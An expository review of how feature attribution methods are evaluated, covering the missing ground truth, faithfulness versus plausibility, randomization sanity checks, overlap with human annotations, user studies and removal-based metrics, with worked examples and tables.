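# Subjectivity and domain specificity of evaluation metrics for feature attribution methods

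## What attribution scores claim and what Yang and Kim objected to

Feature attribution is a way of explaining a single output of a machine-learning model. It gives a score to every part of the input, which might be a photograph, a sentence or a loan application, and people read each score as the amount that part contributed to the output. Developers use the scores to check whether a model relies on something it should ignore, and clinicians can use them to check that a diagnosis rests on medical evidence. In the United States, a lender who refuses credit must state the principal reasons, and researchers at the bank Wells Fargo have proposed using attribution scores to pick those reasons. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) discuss all of these uses in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. A misleading score does harm in each of them, for example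 by leading a developer to repair the wrong part of the model.

Researchers have proposed dozens of attribution methods, and these often disagree about the same output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means that both rank the features in the same order and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated.

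Choosing between methods therefore takes an evaluation metric, a procedure that grades attributions. Attributions are harder to grade than classifiers, because test images come with correct labels but nobody knows which features are important to a trained classifier. Yang and Kim (2019), in *BIM*, whose objections shaped much of this topic, call this the lack of ground truth, the correct answer against which one checks a measurement. Every metric uses some substitute for the missing answer, and the usual complaint is that the substitutes are subjective or domain-specific. Each of these words covers several complaints, which need separating before anyone can test them.

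### Models, features and scores

Here, a model is a function f that takes an input x = (x₁, …, x_d) and returns a number f(x). If the model sorts inputs into several classes, f(x) is its score for the class under discussion. Each xᵢ is a feature, such as a pixel, a word, or a column in a table. An attribution is a list φ = (φ₁, …, φ_d) with one score per feature. For an image, researchers usually draw this list as a heatmap, called an attribution map or saliency map.

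The score that takes the least computation is the gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output changes when feature i changes slightly. Gradients in deep networks vary erratically from pixel to pixel, so SmoothGrad averages them over many copies of the input, each with random noise added. Yang and Kim average the signed gradients, but Sarpong and Commey average their absolute values, so a pixel whose gradient flips between positive and negative will score near zero on the first formula and high on the second. Gradient times input is xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ, so a feature whose value is zero always scores zero.

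A gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of x, which can mislead badly. Sarpong and Commey give the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1. Moving x from 0 to 1 raises the output by about 0.993, yet the gradient at 1 is only about 0.034, because the curve has flattened out by then. Integrated Gradients deals with this by starting from a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of the features (often an all-black image), and adding up gradients along the straight line from x′ to x:

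φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, this gives the full 0.993. With any number of features, the scores sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

Two more methods use gradients inside the network. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient backwards through the layers as usual but sets negative values to zero at each rectifier, a common unit that passes positive numbers on and turns negative ones into zero. Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, which process images through layers of small filters. It takes the grids of filter responses from the last convolutional layer, weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, adds the grids up and keeps the positive part. It then enlarges the resulting coarse map to the size of the image.

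Other methods don't need gradients and only run the model on altered inputs. Occlusion covers a patch of the input with a replacement value (zero, a mean, noise, a blur) and scores the patch by the drop in output, f(x) − f(x with the patch replaced). LIME replaces many random groups of features, records the outputs, and fits a simple model to them, usually a linear one with few terms. The fit gives more weight to variants close to x, and the coefficients are the scores. Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. For attribution, every feature starts at its replacement value and the features are restored one at a time. The Shapley value of feature i is the average change in output when it is restored, taken over all possible orders. An exact calculation for d features takes 2^d evaluations, which is infeasible beyond around 20 features,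 so in practice people sample or exploit the structure of particular models.

Yang and Kim also tested TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). Unlike the other methods, it scores a concept that a person has named, such as "dog", for a whole class of outputs, and it produces one number per concept instead of a map over pixels. The user supplies examples with and without the concept (Yang and Kim used 100 images of each). A simple classifier then finds the direction in the network's internal activations that separates the two groups. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which a small step in that direction raises the class score.

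### A function with no answer key

Ground truth for attribution can be missing even when a function is simple enough to understand completely, so the difficulty of understanding large networks is only part of the reason it is missing. Let f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂), take the input (1, 1), and let 0 be the replacement value. The output is 1. How much did each feature contribute?

| Procedure | Calculation for x₁ | Scores for (x₁, x₂) | Meaning of a score |
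|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one feature at a time | f(1,1) − f(0,1) = 1 − 1 | (0, 0) | the loss when this feature alone disappears |
| Restore one feature at a time | f(1,0) − f(0,0) = 1 − 0 | (1, 1) | the gain when this feature alone is present |
| Shapley values | average of 1 (restored first) and 0 (restored second) | (1/2, 1/2) | an equal share of the joint effect |

These calculations are all correct, and max is fully understood. Which scores to use depends on whether someone wants to know if x₁ was necessary for the output (the scores of zero) or would have been enough on its own (the scores of one). The gradient doesn't settle the choice, because at (1, 1) increasing x₁ slightly raises the output, while decreasing it slightly has no effect. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) doesn't settle it either. Its straight path follows the line x₁ = x₂, where max has a kink at every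 point, so the result depends on how the software handles ties.

Sarpong and Commey make the same point with the product x₁ × x₂, again at (1, 1). For the product, removing one feature at a time gives (1, 1) and restoring one at a time gives (0, 0), the reverse of max. Shapley values are (1/2, 1/2) for both functions, so they don't distinguish a model in which either feature suffices from one that needs both. Attributions can also depend on the baseline. Moving the product's baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes Integrated Gradients from (1/2, 1/2) to (0, 1), because only x₂ then differs from the baseline and can receive any attribution.

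Defenders of Shapley values can point out that they are the only scores that satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions, including that the scores sum to the total change in output and that interchangeable features get equal scores. For max at (1, 1), those two conditions are enough to force (1/2, 1/2). But people impose these conditions on the scores, and anyone who takes 1/2 as a forecast of what will happen when x₁ is replaced will be wrong, since the output will not change. This situation is realistic. Shanklin and colleagues describe a credit model that applies a penalty if either of two factors is adverse. When both are adverse, replacing one leaves the penalty in place, so a procedure that tests factors one at a time attributes the penalty to neither, although both contribute to it.

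The meaning of a list of scores depends on how one reads it, and Shanklin and colleagues distinguish several readings. A reader can take the scores as predictions of how the output will change when each feature changes, as a ranking of the features, or only as a way to pick out the top few. If max is given a third feature that it ignores, the Shapley explanation is (1/2, 1/2, 0). This list is false as a set of predictions about single replacements, defensible as a ranking, and right as a selection, because x₁ and x₂ together account for the whole output. An evaluator has to choose one of these readings before a metric can be used to grade anything. One who checks attributions by deleting single features has in effect chosen (0, 0, 0) as the correct answer for this function, and will mark down the Shapley explanation for dividing the credit between x₁ and x₂.

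However, all three procedures in the table give the ignored feature a score of zero, so a method that scored it highly would be wrong on all three readings. Evaluators can rely on cases like this, where a feature clearly matters less than another or not at all, even when the exact scores are open to dispute.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose a classifier relied on the grass in a photograph of a dog. An attribution map that outlines the dog would look right to most people, but it would be wrong. An accurate map would highlight the grass, and the same people might mistake it for a malfunction.

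Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. An explanation can easily have one without the other. For example, developers can train a text generator on human-written explanations and attach it to a model, and it will produce fluent reasons that may have no connection to the model's decision. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model reached the prediction. For that judge, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind.

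They also argue that human judgement of an explanation can measure only plausibility. People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model well enough to tell, they would not need the explanation. This seems right for an ordinary trained network, but it does not hold for max, where anyone can work out which claims are true, or for a model that researchers have built or trained so that they know in advance what it depends on. The argument rules out asking people whether a heatmap looks right, but it still allows comparing the heatmap with something people know independently about the model.

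Researchers who want explanations to be faithful disagree somewhat about what they should be faithful to. Jacovi and Goldberg refer to the model's reasoning, while Shanklin and colleagues define faithfulness by the model's behaviour on a particular input, which an evaluator can observe by changing the input and watching the output. An explanation can be faithful to the behaviour but not the reasoning, because two networks may give the same outputs and compute them differently. Most attribution metrics are based on behaviour, and faithfulness here means how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. Metrics have also multiplied because anything deeper is hard to observe. The 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes that since nobody can observe the decision process directly, researchers assess faithfulness through proxies with different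 assumptions, and their conclusions vary across tasks and models.

Jacovi and Goldberg caution that an explanation will always be wrong on some input, because it simplifies the model and so loses information. Proving a method unfaithful by counterexample is therefore too easy to be of much use. They prefer metrics that measure how faithful a method is, and on which models, tasks or inputs. This is sensible, but it makes the lack of an answer key a bigger problem, because measuring degrees of faithfulness requires a scale.

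### What "subjective" and "domain-specific" can mean

An evaluation may be subjective because it rests on a viewer's impression, as when a researcher compares several heatmaps side by side and prefers one. Casper (2023), in the forum post *EIS IV*, complains that researchers sometimes simply declare their methods successful after inspecting the output, citing a 2021 paper whose authors call their method "obviously better" than the alternatives. Another viewer of the same images might disagree, and there would be no way to settle the matter.

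"Subjective" can also mean that the verdict depends on settings the evaluator picks, such as a replacement value, a threshold or a type of disturbance. Nobody needs to look at a heatmap, and anyone who runs the same code gets the same number, but that number still depends on the evaluator's earlier judgement. The infidelity metric, for example, disturbs the input at random, uses the attribution to predict the change in output, and averages the squared error of the prediction. Sarpong and Commey point out that the result depends on the distribution from which the evaluator draws the disturbances. With Gaussian noise the metric tests robustness to noise, and with disturbances that hit only a few features it tests the effect of removing them. Replacing impressions with numbers removes the first kind of subjectivity but may not remove this one. Publishing the settings lets others vary them, but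 it does not show that they were the right ones.

The term "domain-specific" is even less precise. Sometimes it means that a metric can be computed only for certain data. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram* (2022) distinguishes localization metrics, which check whether high scores fall on the right part of the input, from perturbation metrics, which alter the input and measure how the output changes. Localization metrics need extra annotations, such as boxes around the objects in a photograph, which few datasets have. Perturbation metrics apply more widely because they don't need these annotations. Even without that requirement, the type of data can make a metric hard to use. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that tests of whether an explanation survives tiny changes to the input are hard to apply to text, because words, unlike pixel values, can't be changed in small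 increments.

At other times the complaint is that a ranking of methods does not carry over from one dataset to another, even though the metric can be computed on both. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) found that results on one image dataset did not necessarily generalize to others, so the problem arises even among image datasets. In principle, more experiments can show how widely a ranking holds.

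"Domain-specific" can also mean that what counts as a good explanation depends on the application. A doctor looking for any sign that a model relies on a scanner's watermark can tolerate false alarms, but someone who must give a refused applicant two reasons needs both to be correct. More experiments would not remove this dependence, and it is not obviously a defect. A metric that suits only some uses is a problem mainly when researchers present it as a general measure of quality.

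### What Yang and Kim wrote

Yang and Kim's charge of subjectivity is narrower than later accounts suggest. It applies to qualitative assessment by human viewers, not to quantitative metrics. They observe that researchers often assess explanations by having people inspect them to see whether those people "understand" the output. They grant that this has much value but call it "vulnerable to bias and subjectivity", because an explanation can appeal to people without reflecting what the model based its prediction on. This is the gap between plausibility and faithfulness, though Yang and Kim do not use those terms.

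Yang and Kim have other criticisms of removal tests, in which an evaluator deletes or restores features in order of their attribution and records the change in output. In the first version of their paper, they say little more than that such tests have to infer whether an attribution is correct. The revised version, *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, raises four specific difficulties.

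- Deleting features creates out-of-distribution inputs, unlike anything the model met in training. Its output on them may be arbitrary, and a drop may reflect the strangeness of the input and not the importance of what is missing.
- Retraining the model on the altered data makes such inputs familiar, but the evaluator is then measuring a new model, while the attribution explains the old one.
- The set of important features need not be unique. If either of two sets is enough for the prediction, as with the two arguments of max, removing one of them may change nothing.
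- Retraining is expensive, because the evaluator has to train afresh for each method and for each amount of deletion.

Only the first of these has much to do with subjectivity, and only with the kind that comes from settings, because how unusual the altered input is for the model depends on the replacement value. The third is the most far-reaching because it would remain even with unlimited computing power and realistic altered inputs.

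Yang and Kim also argue that no single method is best. For their benchmark, they trained models whose relative dependence on certain objects they knew beforehand. The plain gradient did well on two of their metrics and poorly on a third. They conclude that whether a method is good depends heavily on the type of mistake to be avoided in the final task. This is the sense of "domain-specific" that concerns the application, and they present it as a finding about explanations in general, so it applies to their own metrics too. The phrase "domain-specific" is a later summary and appears in neither version of the paper. They do use "application specific", but only to describe a threshold in one of their metrics, the smallest change in a heatmap that a viewer would notice. They set it at 10 per cent after looking at examples. They therefore relied a little on visual judgement, which they warn against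 at the start of the paper, but this reflects the difficulty of avoiding it more than any carelessness on their part.

Yang and Kim's paper is easy to confuse with one by a different Yang from the same year, *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Yang, Du and Hu, 2019). That paper reviews ways of evaluating explanations of all kinds, and the phrase "subjective nature of explanations" comes from it. Fan Yang and colleagues hold that ground truth is missing largely because users want different things. The engineers of a self-driving car may prefer a detailed explanation for safety, while its driver may prefer a short one that is quick to read. They therefore include persuasibility, the usefulness of an explanation to its users, among three properties to evaluate. The other two are fidelity, their word for faithfulness, and generalizability, how well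 the knowledge in an explanation holds up on new cases. Like Yang and Kim, they deny that human satisfaction can be the only standard, and they warn that pursuing it may produce explanations that persuade people instead of interpreting the system. But they regard the human response as part of what makes an explanation good, whereas Yang and Kim regard it as a source of error in judging whether the explanation is correct.

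## Judging explanations by human impressions and human annotations

People take part in evaluation in three main ways. They look at attribution maps and judge whether they make sense, mark the regions a map should highlight, or use maps in a study that records their opinions or their success at a task. Yang and Kim's charge of subjectivity applies to the first. The other two produce numbers, but those numbers still depend on decisions by annotators, evaluators and users.

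### Looking at maps

In the simplest procedure, a researcher computes maps for a few images with several methods and says which look best. The researcher picks the images and the colour scheme, and may be the only viewer. In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on evaluation metrics, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) warn that this invites cherry-picking. They add that people rate the same explanation differently depending on the task and their cultural background. They also point out that even a careful viewer can't tell whether an unexpected map, like the one that highlighted the grass around the dog, comes from a flawed classifier or a faulty explanation.

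Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a map can look convincing without proving much. They ran an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image, on photographs from ImageNet. An edge detector uses no classifier or training data, but its output looked very similar to the maps from several attribution methods, so viewers who expect to see an object's outline will be satisfied by either.

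### Randomizing the model's weights

Adebayo and colleagues therefore proposed a test of whether a map depends on the model at all. The test assumes only that a map explaining a trained network should change when someone destroys what the network has learned, so the evaluator doesn't need to know which features matter. The evaluator computes a map for the trained network, replaces the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and computes the map again. The evaluator then randomizes the remaining layers in turn, working back toward the input until all the weights are random, and compares each new map with the original. In a variant, the evaluator randomizes one layer at a time, leaving the others as trained.

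Adebayo and colleagues used four measures of similarity for the comparison. Two were rank correlations between the pixel scores, one with the signs kept and one with absolute values. The third was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch, and the fourth compared the directions of edges in the two maps. All four averaged near zero for comparisons between a map and random noise.

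The plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed substantially when layers were randomized. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation by Grad-CAM, barely changed however many layers were random. On a network that estimates a child's age from bone X-rays, guided backpropagation gave virtually indistinguishable maps for the trained network and one with completely random weights, so a clinician could not use such a map to check what the network had learned.

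For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on the measure. A viewer could still make out a bird after several blocks of layers had become random. SSIM, the edge comparison and the measures that ignore signs also showed this similarity, but the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost immediately. Both methods multiply gradients by the input, so the outline of the image survives even when the gradients are random, while the signs get scrambled. These methods will therefore pass if the evaluator treats the sign as part of the explanation, but may fail if the evaluator discards it. The measures also differed when *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a newer type of network, where rank correlation fell more steeply than ordinary (Pearson) correlation after the final classification layer was randomized.

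Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the randomization test to rank methods. Guided backpropagation did worse than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients in that test, but clearly better than all three in a removal test that replaced the highest-scoring patches of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred copies. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that removal tests also have faults, so the disagreement alone doesn't show which result to believe. Their two explanations for the disagreement are more persuasive than the disagreement itself.

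One is that noise does well. SSIM multiplies two factors for each patch, and the second is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within the patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Suppose that both variances are 1 and C is 0.01. With a covariance of 0.5 the factor is about 0.5, but for unrelated maps the covariance is zero and the factor drops to about 0.005. Low similarity counts as success here, so a procedure that ignored the model and returned fresh random numbers each time would get a nearly perfect result. Gradients in deep networks behave rather like noise, which gives them an advantage that has nothing to do with faithfulness.

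The other explanation is that randomizing the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. If the network is g(φ(x)), where φ is the intact lower part and g the randomized upper part, it can't respond to a pixel that φ doesn't respond to, whatever the weights in g. A faithful map should give that pixel a score near zero both before and after randomization. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized a layer of one such network, its class scores remained significantly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should not have changed much. They conclude that the test can show whether randomization affects a method's maps at all, but can't rank the methods that pass.

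These arguments are weaker when every layer is random, and guided backpropagation still produced nearly the same map in that case. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, question even this result. An untrained network can still respond to the objects in an image. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, each image contains only a digit, so a correct map for the trained network and a map for a random one may both highlight it. The similarity would then be due to the task and not to a fault in the method.

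To check this, Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which a correct map has to differ from that of an untrained network. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digits and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the addition, each with 99 per cent accuracy. In another, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted the relevant object, and their maps differed clearly from those of a random network. The evidence is mostly example maps judged by eye, but the viewers knew which object the network had to use. Yona and Greenfeld agree that nobody should explain a model with a method that ignores it. They conclude that a fair version of the test may be too easy to separate existing methods.

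Hedström et al. (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, tried to fix the test with two modifications, which *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) also develops. Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomisation test) uses repeated sampling to reduce the influence of noise. Efficient MPRT drops the similarity measure, randomizes the whole network and measures how much more complex the explanation becomes. An explanation that is pure noise should show no increase, because it is equally complex before and after. Hedström et al. report that both versions make the metric more reliable. But the evaluator still has to decide how to measure complexity, and Yona and Greenfeld's objection remains because someone still chose the task the network was trained on.

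### Overlap with human annotations

A map can change with the model and still highlight the wrong features. To check where it points, evaluators often compare it with a box or outline that a person has drawn around the labelled object. The evaluator supplies the map, the annotation and a rule for comparing them, and gets back a score between 0 and 1. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, describe the common rules. The pointing game counts a hit if the highest-scoring pixel lies inside the box and a miss if it does not:

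pointing game score = hits / (hits + misses)

Intersection over union (IoU) uses more of the map. The evaluator turns the map into a mask A by keeping the pixels whose scores exceed a cutoff, and compares it with the annotated region G:

IoU = |A ∩ G| / |A ∪ G|

Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one. It is 1 when the regions coincide and 0 when they don't overlap. A third rule, weakly supervised localization, draws a box around the mask and counts the map as correct if the IoU of the two boxes exceeds 0.5.

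Suppose that a classifier recognizes horses only by a photographer's watermark in the corner, and that each photograph is divided into 100 squares, of which the horse fills 30 and the watermark another 4. A perfectly faithful map highlights the 4 watermark squares. It shares no squares with the annotation of the horse, so its IoU is 0/34 = 0, and it misses in every round of the pointing game. A program that finds horses without using the classifier highlights all 30 horse squares and scores 30/30 = 1 on IoU and 1 on the pointing game. Both metrics therefore give the worst possible score to the map that would have revealed the classifier's reliance on the watermark.

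Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* that disagreement with a human annotation can't show that an attribution is wrong, because neural networks don't have to reach decisions as people do. As an example, they trained a language model to answer multiple-choice questions about short texts, then deleted the questions. The model gave the same answer in 64 per cent of cases, usually with little loss of confidence. Human annotators would surely mark the question as important, but an attribution that gave it a low score might be right.

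The experiment shows that we can't assume the model needs the information a person would need, but it doesn't quite prove that the model ignored the question when it was there. As with the max function, the question and the answer options might each have been enough, so deleting one wouldn't change the output. Ju and colleagues concede that overlap with human annotations has some value. Most attribution methods don't use the annotations, so a match probably reflects something about the model. This defence is weaker for images, where a method that mostly traces edges may match the annotation because objects have edges.

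The cutoff in IoU is a further source of judgement. Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, compared seven methods on 500 photographs of skin lesions, using a network trained to recognize melanoma and outlines of each lesion as annotations. XRAI, one of the seven, scores whole regions instead of single pixels. These are the average IoU values at three cutoffs, on a scale where the highest score in a map is 1:

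| Method | Cutoff 0.3 | Cutoff 0.5 | Cutoff 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.151 | 0.079 | 0.041 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 0.143 | 0.079 | 0.047 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.020 |

LIME rises from fourth place to first although its score never changes. It rates whole patches of the image, and its mask is the same at all three cutoffs, whereas the other masks shrink as the cutoff rises. An evaluator could therefore make LIME look mediocre or excellent by changing the cutoff, even with the same maps.

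Aksoy also writes that the cutoff can alter rankings "by over 200 percentage points", which overstates the finding. That figure is how much the IoU of plain Integrated Gradients at a single cutoff differs from its score across all cutoffs, and this method ranks last in every column. The change in LIME's rank is better evidence of threshold bias.

To avoid depending on a single cutoff, Aksoy calculates IoU at 19 cutoffs from 0.05 to 0.95 and takes the area under the resulting curve. XRAI then ranks first and LIME second. Giving every cutoff equal weight is also a choice, however. The object's size still affects the results, with Grad-CAM ranking sixth for small lesions and third for large ones. The watermark problem also remains, because the lesion outline is still the standard of correctness.

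Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, tried to improve the annotation itself. An ordinary outline treats every pixel of a cat as equally important, so they asked ten people per image to circle the areas that best explained the object, and combined the answers into a graded mask. Faces tended to count for more than the rest of the body. The researchers compared this mask with a map's actual scores, so they needed no cutoff. However, they also deleted everything outside the object's outline to correct for unsteady hands, so no background feature can count as important, even if the model relies on it. The benchmark measures agreement with people in a form that others can reproduce, and Mohseni and colleagues say it is not meant to measure fidelity to the model.

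### Asking users for ratings

Mohseni and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate Grad-CAM maps of cats and dogs from 1 to 10 on "how good" the AI was at explaining the object. The ratings correlated only moderately with the maps' scores against the graded masks (0.43) and weakly with their scores against plain outlines (0.27). No map received a rating below 3, though several scored very low against both kinds of annotation.

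The ratings also varied with the map's appearance and the type of error. People rated LIME's blocky maps lower than Grad-CAM's smooth ones, and the relation between ratings and mask scores differed between the two methods. They were also more critical of maps that missed part of the object than of maps that highlighted the background. This second tendency matters more when checking a model, because highlighted background can be the first sign that a classifier relies on something it should ignore. Mohseni and colleagues call these patterns biases, but they measured them against other people's annotations. The results therefore show that two kinds of human judgement disagree, but not which is closer to what the model does.

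*Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang et al., 2022) identifies a more basic problem with asking participants which explanation is "better". Without a stated goal, each participant has to guess what the word means.

### Measuring whether explanations help

A study can avoid this vagueness by giving people a task with right answers and measuring how often they succeed. The evaluator chooses the participants, the task, the images and what to compare the maps with.

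Nguyen and colleagues asked 320 lay users to decide whether a classifier had labeled images correctly. All of them saw each image with its label and the classifier's confidence, and some saw nothing else. Others also saw a Grad-CAM map, a map from Extremal Perturbation (which searches for a small set of pixels that maximizes the class score), the three most similar training images with the same label, or a heatmap from a program that finds the main object in a picture without using the classifier. Half of the study used ImageNet and half used Stanford Dogs, which requires telling apart 120 breeds. The classifier had labeled a third of the images correctly and a third incorrectly, and the researchers had slightly altered the remaining third to fool it.

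| Shown in addition to the confidence score | ImageNet, % correct | Stanford Dogs, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation map | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Heatmap that ignores the classifier | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three nearest training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, the nearest training images helped people significantly more than Grad-CAM did, and the three kinds of heatmap didn't differ significantly. On dogs, people did significantly worse with either Extremal Perturbation or the nearest images than with the confidence score alone. Eleven machine-learning researchers also did the ImageNet task, and those shown the nearest images did better than those shown Grad-CAM (77 against 68 per cent), though each group had only five or six people.

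Attribution maps could still help people judge a classifier's labels. Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy for unaltered ImageNet photographs, weighting each kind of image by how often it occurs. A simple rule that accepted labels above a confidence cutoff was right 80.8 per cent of the time. People who saw only the confidence score reached 84.8 per cent, and those shown a heatmap reached up to 88.8 per cent. Such results depend on the mix of images, because most explanations made people more willing to accept the classifier's label. This raises accuracy when the classifier is usually right and lowers it when the images are chosen to fool it.

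The same study correlated human accuracy with scores on the pointing game, IoU and weakly supervised localization. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations were 0.21, 0.22 and 0.15. For Grad-CAM on dogs, and for Extremal Perturbation on both datasets, they were between −0.12 and 0.07. So a map that matched the annotation well was hardly more likely to help people. However, the study covered only two methods, and only images that the classifier got right. As few as two people may have seen a given image with a given map, so chance will have weakened the correlations. The study also compared images rather than methods, so it gives little evidence about whether the metrics could pick the more helpful of many methods.

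There is a good case for taking results like these as the final standard. If an explanation exists to help people, whether it helps is the right thing to measure, and the accuracy of people's decisions is no more subjective than a classifier's accuracy. Liao and colleagues argue that evaluations should reflect the needs of real users, because criteria such as faithfulness don't capture everything people want from an explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues review metrics that don't involve people, but still call human evaluation the gold standard for judging whether explanations assist humans.

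The results of a human study depend on the task, and people can do well on some tasks with explanations that contain no accurate information about the model. People can often judge whether a photograph shows a lorikeet without knowing which pixels the classifier used, and in Nguyen and colleagues' study a heatmap that ignored the classifier did about as well as Grad-CAM. Testing whether explanations reveal reliance on a watermark requires a different task, such as finding a trigger that researchers have planted in the model. Human studies take too much time and money to repeat for every new method, so Yang and Kim describe their own benchmark as a cheap check to run before them, not a replacement for them.

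## Removing features and measuring the change in output

If a feature matters to a model, removing it should change the output. Removal tests score attributions on this basis, without human viewers or annotations. They work even for the classifier that recognizes horses by a watermark, because covering the watermark changes its output and covering the horse does not. In an image, the evaluator has to replace a pixel rather than delete it, since the network needs a number in every position. Many objections to removal tests concern how the replacement affects the model.

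### How the tests score an attribution

The evaluator ranks the features by attribution, replaces the highest-ranked one (or the highest few per cent) and records the model's output for the class being explained. The evaluator then replaces the next batch as well, records the output again, and continues up to some limit. The score is the average of the recorded outputs, or equivalently the area under their curve. If the top-ranked features matter to the model, the output falls early and the average is low.

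This approach has many variants. Let x∖S be the input with every feature in the set S replaced, and x[S] the input with only the features in S unchanged. Tₖ is the set of the k features with the highest attributions, Bₖ the set of the k with the lowest, d the number of features, and L the largest number removed or restored. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) gives the formulas for comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and the others come from Gevaert and colleagues.

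| Metric | Formula | Better score |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion, most important first | (1/L) Σₖ f(x∖Tₖ) | low |
| Deletion, least important first | (1/L) Σₖ f(x∖Bₖ) | high |
| Insertion | (1/L) Σₖ f(x[Tₖ]) | high |
| Comprehensiveness | (1/d) Σₖ [f(x) − f(x∖Tₖ)] | high |
| Sufficiency | (1/d) Σₖ [f(x) − f(x∖Bₖ)] | low |
| Sensitivity-n | correlation, over random sets S of n features, between the sum of φᵢ in S and f(x) − f(x∖S) | high |
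| Infidelity | average, over random disturbances I, of [Σᵢ Iᵢφᵢ − (f(x) − f(x − I))]² | low |

Several of these metrics are closely related. If the evaluator removes every feature in turn, comprehensiveness equals f(x) minus the deletion score. Insertion starts from an input made entirely of replacement values and restores the most important features first, so a full run produces the same altered inputs as deleting the least important features first, but in reverse order.

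Sensitivity-n and infidelity use the sizes of the scores, while the other five metrics use only their order. Attributions of (100, 1) and (2, 1) therefore get the same deletion score. Using the sizes makes methods harder to compare, because they produce scores on different scales. For infidelity, Gevaert and colleagues first multiply each attribution by the constant that makes its predictions fit best.

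### What the evaluator has to choose

The formulas don't specify the replacement value, and the choice can determine the result even for very simple models. One such model is f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + x₂, which outputs 1.8 at the input (0.5, 0.8). An evaluator might replace features with 0 or with typical values from the data, such as 0.4 for x₁ and 0.1 for x₂.

| Replacement values | Output without x₁ | Output without x₂ | Output without both | Deletion score, x₁ first | Deletion score, x₂ first |
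|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| (0.4, 0.1) | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.25 | 1.0 |

Replacing features with zeros favors the ranking that puts x₁ first. Replacing them with typical values favors the ranking that puts x₂ first, because x₁ was already close to its typical value and replacing it changes the output little. Both results are valid, but they measure importance relative to different reference points, an input of zeros and a typical input. Integrated Gradients also depends on the choice of reference point, which it calls a baseline. Its scores are (1.0, 0.8) with a baseline of (0, 0) and (0.2, 0.7) with a baseline of (0.4, 0.1), so it scores better in each test only when its baseline matches the evaluator's replacement values.

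Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, proved a general version of this for linear models. If the evaluator replaces features with zero, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE (which scores pixels by covering random parts of the image) achieve the best possible deletion score. If the evaluator instead adds uniform noise to the features, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal, because the size of the change depends only on a feature's weight, not its value. A removal test therefore partly measures whether the method and the evaluator define an absent feature in the same way.

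Deep networks show the same dependence. Picard and colleagues ranked more than 15 attribution methods by deletion score on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and the ranking changed considerably with the replacement value. Insertion gave much steadier rankings, but it starts from an image that contains none of the original photograph, and 80 per cent of its score came from images far from anything in the training data. The methods that score well on insertion may simply be those that restore something recognizable soonest.

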